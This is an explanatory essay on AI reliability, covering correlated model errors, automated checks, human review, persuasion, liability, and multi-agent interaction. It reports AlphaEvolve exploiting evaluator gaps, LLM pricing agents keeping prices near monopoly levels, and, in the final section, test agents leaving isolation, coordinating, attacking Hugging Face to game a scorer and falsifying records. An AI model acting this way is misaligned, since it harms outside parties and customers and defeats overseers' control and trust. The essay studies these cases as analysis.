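Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such comparisons can make models look more alike than they are. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Random guessing is a poor baseline because some questions are harder than others. Two students who have never met will both get the easy questions right and both miss many of the hard ones.

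Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each is wrong on 40 percent of the test, and both are wrong on 25 percent. Multiplying the two error rates, which ignores difficulty, would give only 16 percent. Their error correlation is 0.375, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between models from different families.

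In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from exam research. The method estimates each model's ability, θ, how easy each item is, d, and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, a. The chance of a correct response is Φ(aθ + d), where Φ converts any number into a probability. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for wrong answers that models choose especially often. After these adjustments, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

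Their second experiment shows why this isn't conclusive. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for AI models, so the method must infer this from the models' own answers. If every model has the same fault, the method counts the questions they get wrong as hard and doesn't detect the fault. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated. The similarity among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of the same questions right. They got the same result with 57 small programs they had trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were of one type and looked unrelated until the analysis included the other types.

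So the models on Helm may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the data can't reveal the similarity. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and their results are clearer. They fall into two clusters, which seem to reflect who developed the models and how, more than which subjects the models are good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the monoculture there is real. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers should choose a baseline they can justify and check whether other reasonable ones give the same result.

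The cause of the overlap affects what the insurer should do about the mistakes that get past the second model, though not how many there are. If the two models share a fault, a model with different training might catch the mistakes. If the claims are simply hard, another model will probably fail too, and the insurer would do better to get more evidence, for instance by calling the plumber.

Gaps in shared training data can cause several models to make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer can train several models on one dataset without having them all fail on the same people. Some errors come from chance events during training, and retraining can remove them. But if the dataset contains no example of some rare group, every model trained on it may fail on that group, however many times it is retrained. Collecting more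 data can solve this problem. Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves an unusual kind of pipe. A random sample of 1,000 claims has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these claims, while a sample of 5,000 has a chance of less than 1 percent.

### Do people pick up the models' errors?

If many people consult the same few models, the people's mistakes could become correlated too. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, first made forecasts for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

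That correlation is weaker evidence of shared faults than it seems. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so both models' errors include the same outcome. If two forecasters each tossed a coin to choose between 40 and 60 percent for every question, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts were independent. Spiro notes that human forecasters usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

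Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence of the models was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36).

The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real one. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the three models, because the forecasters as a group were much more accurate than any of them. People who trust a chatbot more than their own judgement may behave differently.

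### Better for each firm, worse for all

In a monoculture, many decisions depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. People usually worry that it will fail suddenly, like a crop that a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also do harm when nothing unusual happens, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before.

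Suppose two insurers each want to hire one adjuster from the same three applicants, two good and one bad. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available. An insurer can rely on its own interviewers or on an algorithm that gives both insurers the same list. The interviewers put the bad applicant first 20 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 50 percent. The algorithm puts the bad applicant first only 10 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 50 percent, so it is the better judge. These are an insurer's chances of making a good hire:

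| | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own interviewers | 76% | 74.25% |
| Algorithm | 83% | 75% |

Each insurer does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 75 percent chance of a good hire, compared with 76 percent if both had kept their interviewers. The insurer that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is the bad applicant 40 percent of the time. Its own interviewers would have made a new assessment of the two remaining applicants.

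The loss is small in this example and in the cases for which Kleinberg and Raghavan give figures. In one case, the firms together do about 4 percent worse than they would with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the interviewers, everyone is better off using it. Under some realistic models of the errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm.

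Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the damage from monoculture. They assume that no hire has a negative value and that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Under these assumptions, firms that each choose their advice selfishly get at least half the value they could get from the best combination of sources. The paper describes monoculture as "not that bad", and its bound does rule out a collapse, but a firm that lost 40 percent of the value of its hires would still be within it.

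### Rejected by everyone

An applicant whom one firm misjudges can usually try another, but if all the firms use similar models, they may all misjudge the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person* and suggest that sharing data or models makes it more likely.

Elliot Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. In their largest market, 20 firms had the same job description, and each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. If every firm had used the same model, it would have been 75 percent, because they would all have interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

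Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused. It is harder to say how much of the remaining 20 percent was unfair. The 0.3 percent is the figure we would expect if firms picked people by lottery, but some applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so even perfect judges would have rejected them every time.

The simulation also lets firms interview as many of the same people as they like, although each person can accept only one job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with a fixed number of jobs. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 won't get one, whatever method the firms use. A shared algorithm only changes which people are hired and which firms they join.

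Applicants whom the shared algorithm rates highly get many offers and can take the one they like best. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, so applicants do better on average. Firms do worse, because a strong applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no job. When firms judge separately, an applicant has many chances to impress one, and almost all the jobs go to the best people if there are many firms and extreme misjudgements are rare.

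When firms judge applicants separately, people who can apply widely also have a greater advantage. In a second simulation by Elliot Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one model. The simulation also confirmed that applicants got the best matches when all firms used a single model. Among the markets that used AI, firms did best when each used one of the newest models. Those models were more alike than models picked at random, but their accuracy mattered more than variety.

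Peng and Garg's reassuring result for applicants depends on firms having a fixed number of places to fill, but insurers don't have a fixed number of customers to accept. If all insurers used one model and it wrongly marked a street as likely to flood, the homeowners there might be unable to get cover anywhere, and nobody else would gain from their loss.

### What a second supplier adds

Buying models from two suppliers protects the insurer if one of them raises its prices, withdraws a model or releases a bad update. It also protects against some breakdowns, though both suppliers may depend on the same cloud company.

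The protection against mistakes is weaker. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they agree on about 89 percent of claims. About 5 percent of those shared answers are wrong, compared with 1.2 percent if the errors were unrelated. Agreement therefore halves the risk of a mistake, which is useful for a claim worth a few hundred dollars but doesn't justify paying an expensive one without further checks. An adjuster can review the other 11 percent of claims, where the models disagree.

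The insurer can measure how often its own two models make the same mistakes by running both on 1,000 old claims with known answers. If each gets 100 wrong, they should share about 10 mistakes if their errors are unrelated, and about 46 if the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The insurer should also test a second copy of the first model with a different role. If that copy catches nearly as many mistakes as the other company's model, the second contract is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever either supplier released a new model, because a more accurate pair may also share a larger part of its remaining mistakes.

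## Can software checks and human decisions keep the system on course?

A long job can fail often even when each step is very reliable. If a system gets each of 50 steps right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job, it completes only 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, of its jobs. Now add a check after every step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten. An error then survives in only one step in 1,000, and the system completes 0.999^50, or about 95 percent. In general, the success rate is

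(1 − p × (1 − c))^n

where *n* is the number of steps, *p* is the error rate per step and *c* is the share of errors that the check catches and repairs.

One check at the end can do nearly as well. If it rejects nine in ten failed jobs, and the system restarts each rejected job from the beginning until it passes, about 94 percent of the results are right. But each job takes about 1.55 attempts on average, and the system can't redo a step such as sending money.

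The formula assumes that the check never spoils a correct step and that errors are independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs. In an extreme case, 95 percent of jobs never go wrong, while in the other 5 percent each step fails a fifth of the time. The average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but the check now raises the share of jobs completed from 95 percent to about 97 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 35.

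The check's errors also have to be independent of the system's. If the insurer uses a second, equally reliable model as the check, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second model catches only about 59 percent of the first's errors, and the success rate is 82 percent.

A check can catch nine errors in ten and still be useless. For example, nine in ten errors might be badly formatted dates, which a later step would reject anyway, and the tenth a plausible but wrong sum of money. A format check would catch all the bad dates and none of the wrong sums, so about 95 percent of claims would have no wrong sum with or without the check. The insurer therefore needs to know which errors a check catches as well as how many.

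### What software can guarantee

Deterministic software, such as the insurer's payment cap, can guarantee that every output meets a condition, no matter which model produced it. The guarantee fails if the code is wrong or if payments can bypass it.

Software can also make unreliable models useful by sorting their good ideas from their bad ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that works this way. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores programs. Two language models then propose changes, with the faster Gemini Flash supplying many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplying better ones. The evaluator scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round, so a bad idea only wastes some processor time.

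Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. One result was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. Finding such an arrangement is hard, but a program can check it by calculating the distances between the spheres. The system also found a scheduling rule that, according to the company, recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

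In a later study of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that occasionally adding cheaper models sometimes worked better than using only the most powerful ones. They suggest that weaker models add variety. Variety also brings bad ideas, but these do little harm if a reliable evaluator rejects them.

But an evaluator checks only what someone specified, which may differ from what they wanted. Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited gaps in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can test it at only a limited number of points. A function that drops below zero between those points can get a high score without being a solution.

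Writing down what one wants can take much longer than building the check. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve who spent many months discovering hidden constraints that would guide it towards valid solutions. An insurer would find this harder still. If its evaluator scored a claims system only on speed and money saved, the highest-scoring system would refuse every claim on the first day.

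### Proofs that a machine has checked

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who accepts Lean's rules doesn't have to trust the model or check the proof by hand.

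About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest still depend on human readers. OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean version could contain mistakes. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

For a much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's model had formalised all ten arguments in Lean, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The difficulty of the proofs matters as well as their number. When Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem in three dimensions, another AI system could turn their proof into Lean because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary. The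 four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for that system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to read the definitions and the theorem, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but the definitions may not mean what the mathematician intended. For instance, if a definition mistakenly requires whole numbers to be both odd and even, any statement about all such numbers is true, because there are none.

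Lean can't verify claims about how a model found a proof either. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

Lean also cannot judge whether a result is new or important. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians described the release as the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work.

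### Do people improve the decision?

In Drexler's open agency, people choose the plan, and many companies keep a person in charge of final decisions. Most experiments test only whether a person with AI advice performs better than the person or the AI alone.

The influential paper *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which used AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

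The results of combining people with AI depended on which was better on its own. In one experiment, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55 percent of the reviews right alone and 69 percent with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. They got 81 percent of the birds right alone and 90 percent with the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

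Newer studies show much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. It is also slightly unfair to the teams, because luck helps decide which of the two separate scores is higher. Results varied widely. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

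Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the insurer's adjuster might add more by calling the plumber than by rechecking every decision the model makes well.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the earlier experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. When people saw the AI's explanations and also learned the right answers, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. When people saw only the explanations, the pair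 did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No study varied this feedback alone, so something else may explain the difference.

If Berger and colleagues are right, adjusters need to know how their past decisions turned out. This is difficult for an insurer, because a homeowner may accept a wrongful refusal without complaining, and the adjuster then never learns of the mistake.

The experiments also measure performance against an agreed standard. A board that chooses between a cheaper factory and a quieter one is deciding what it wants, and there may be no right answer to compare its choice with. Predicting the costs better than the directors do doesn't make an AI better qualified to choose the company's goals.

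### When review can't keep up

AI can also produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

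Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things at the company also changed, so He et al. attribute only part of this rise to AI, which they estimate raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
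|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller percentage of pull requests than before, but they reviewed more in total because there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before. For every 100 original pull requests, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

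This didn't seem to cause more obvious mistakes. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also didn't measure whether the AI reviewers made the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

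People seem to leave code changes unreviewed because of the volume, not because they place special trust in AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives some support for this from the public code of 224 organisations. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. People also reviewed AI-written changes no less often than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

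The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller changes. But any company whose AI output grows faster than its staff has to choose what people will read. If an insurer's adjusters can review 200 of 4,000 claims, and 5 percent contain mistakes, a random sample will find about 10 mistakes and miss 190, but it will also estimate the overall error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Reviewing the claims on which two models disagree should find more mistakes, but it won't measure how often the models agree on a wrong answer. The insurer therefore needs to review some claims chosen at random and some on which the models disagree.

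### Choosing from a persuasive system's options

People may not decide independently if an AI system describes their options, even when they have time to read everything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people agreed with a British policy position before and after an AI or a human tried to persuade them by text. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions. AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it and studied its answers.

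AI also persuaded people to act. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it produces. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to its share of inaccurate claims.

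A company's directors have more at stake than the people in these experiments and often know more about the subject. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, and a system told to describe options fairly might influence people less. The effects mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but directors who sign a contract the same day would commit the company before that happened.

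The results suggest limiting how much an AI system can write in favour of each option and checking its figures before anyone reads them. A limit would reduce the system's influence but not remove it, since the limited AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater. Directors could also agree on what matters most to them before they see any plans. If a system reduces thirty plans to three, it has made much of the decision, so the directors should also look at a few of the rejected plans.

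### Who answers for the decision

When a decision passes through many parts, each part may contribute only a little to a mistake. Suppose the small model misreads the date of the burst pipe, and the coded rules correctly find that the policy was not in force on the date they were given. The large model then drafts a convincing refusal, and an adjuster signs it after two minutes. The homeowner doesn't need to know which part failed, because her contract is with the insurer, which has to answer to her.

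After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

The insurer's managers still have to find out what went wrong. They can if the system recorded what each part received and produced, and such records are easier to keep with one operator than in an open ecosystem. If the adjuster had no realistic chance of finding the mistake, blaming her because her name is on the letter would be unfair and would not prevent the next one. She can take real responsibility only if she has the evidence, the time to examine it and the authority to say no.

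The European Union's AI Act requires some of this for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but probably not for handling a claim for a flooded kitchen. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their outputs and stop them. Developers must also help the people in charge stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

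These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

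The Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't say how many decisions one person may oversee. A recruitment company could give a trained employee full authority to reverse the AI's decisions and then send her 2,000 applications in each eight-hour shift, leaving her about 14 seconds for each one. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that is enough time for effective oversight.

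## What goes wrong when many agents interact?

Some harms that involve many agents come from the way the agents respond to one another, while others are one agent's fault repeated. An auditor who checks an insurer's claims one at a time can find a wrong date, but won't notice that three builders' agents have responded to one another by settling on the same inflated estimate. Wrong dates can add up without any such interaction. If a model misreads one date in a hundred, 10,000 copies handling one claim each will misread about 100 dates, whether or not the copies interact. To tell which kind of harm they are seeing, researchers can run the same agent alone and check whether the harm disappears.

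Petrol stations in Germany provided something close to this test. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. A fault in one station's software would not explain that difference. The stations weren't using language models, but companies have begun to set prices with those too. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among the companies using generative AI for pricing.

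### Two sellers that avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues simulated markets with two sellers, both run by GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price after seeing recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. Their instructions didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was a computer, and they couldn't send messages. With a production cost of 1, ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92.

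Prices consistently ended up above the competitive level, but how far above depended on a few lines of the instructions. When these lines repeated that profit was the goal, the sellers earned close to a monopolist's profit. When they included a reminder that a lower price usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. Telling the agents to prefer early profit to later profit made almost no difference, although in theory a seller that cares less about future profit should be more willing to cut its price today.

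GPT-4 found a nearly ideal price in all three runs in which it was the only seller, so incompetence doesn't explain the high prices. When two agents competed, each tended to respond to the other's price cuts with cuts of its own over several rounds. The researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that agents kept prices high partly because of how they expected the other seller to react.

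In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, and each seller gained about 43 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. So using a more capable model didn't remove the problem. But these markets had only two sellers, and economists expect high prices to be harder to sustain with more sellers.

### Four sellers and four models

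Lee's experiment had four sellers and varied which models ran them. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all cheap and with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In some markets one model ran all four sellers, in others two models ran two sellers each, and in one arrangement each seller had a different model. Lee ran each of the 11 arrangements 20 times, for 200 rounds. The sellers couldn't communicate.

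A formula decided how much seller *i* sold at price *pᵢ*:

sales = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + the sum of e^(4(2 − pⱼ)) over all four sellers)

The 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each of the four sellers earns about 0.08 a round if they all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08, so every seller has a reason to undercut.

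Lee measures the result with an index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A negative index doesn't necessarily mean low prices, because sellers also lose money if they charge so much that customers leave.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
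|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

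On average, mixing models made little difference. The index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Which models were in the market mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then the Gemini and Claude sellers mostly stopped changing theirs. Markets with Gemini started higher and tended to stay higher. With two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers, customers did about as badly as they would have under a monopoly.

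The market with all four models was much better for customers, and half of its runs ended close to competitive profits. This is some evidence for variety, but Lee tested no markets with three models, or with three copies of one model and one of another. The result may therefore come more from having only one Gemini seller than from having four different models. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the mixing effects was significant in the main test, and only the four-model result passed a second test, narrowly (p = 0.049).

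A single model could also keep prices across a whole market from settling. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT and in 102 of 120 without it. GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, the rivals reacted, and the adjustments continued.

In the mixed markets, some models also gained at others' expense. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price earned each DeepSeek seller more profit than each Gemini seller, by 28 percent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts. A regulator that punished the seller responsible for the high price would therefore punish the one that gained less from it.

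Different instructions can produce the same imbalance between copies of one model. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions. One seller's instructions said that lower prices increase the number of units sold, and that seller charged less and earned more than the other. A company can therefore earn less than a competitor that uses the same model.

Some of the harm in Lee's markets looks like one model's fault repeated in each of its copies. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all four sellers opened at a price of 3.00 and stayed there. Customers paid far more than a monopolist would have charged, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Running Gemini as the only seller would show whether it also gets stuck at that price without rivals.

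"Collusion" may also be the wrong word for what the other sellers did. In the usual economic account, colluding sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a cut. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers rarely punished cuts once prices had settled, which looks more like inertia than an unspoken agreement. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator looking for signs of punishment could miss this behavior.

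### When the buyers have agents too

These experiments simulate customers with a formula that takes every price into account. Real customers may send agents that search badly or choose for poor reasons. If every homeowner's assistant tended to accept the first estimate it received, builders' agents would do better by answering quickly than by charging less. As builders adapted to this flaw in the assistants, homeowners would pay even more.

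*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built. Agents for customers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and make deals. Researchers can measure how much customers gain and how easily other agents manipulate the customers' agents. Because the customers and businesses are synthetic, the simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting how much real people would lose because of them.

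The company that runs a market can also exploit these weaknesses. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The shoppers lost money even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Its home page soon listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of these agents also work as personal assistants or programmers for their owners, so harmful advice on the site could affect an agent that manages somebody's email.

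In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 of the agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms in other communities too. In a study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. If agents copy whatever is popular, a few bad posts could influence many of them.

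These findings describe the agents' behaviour but don't measure damage. It is unclear how much the agents influence one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether their activity is really social or "largely an as-if performance". A model trained on Reddit discussions could write like a Reddit user even if the replies it receives don't affect what it does next. Researchers could test this by hiding replies from some agents and comparing their later behaviour with that of the rest.

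People may also be responsible for some of the activity. The security company Wiz called its report on the site "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" (cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026). Wiz found an exposed database with millions of the keys that programs use to log in to accounts. This was a danger to the agents' owners, but it came from the site's poor security and would have existed even if the agents had not interacted.

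### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and meant each agent to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for others through shared infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

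Early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), said the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the code that proved success, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

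The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One assigned work to hundreds of others and sent roughly 10 percent of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours quickly joined in. Some of their joint efforts ended in conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

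Part of this was the same fault repeated across many copies of one model. They reacted to an impossible task by trying to cheat, and one copy alone might have done the same. Because the agents could communicate, hundreds of them could use a weakness that one had discovered. METR thinks the group achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But nobody ran the same test without the message board, and METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

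METR's account has other weaknesses. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Agents had also falsified actions in about 7 percent of the records, apparently in small experiments.

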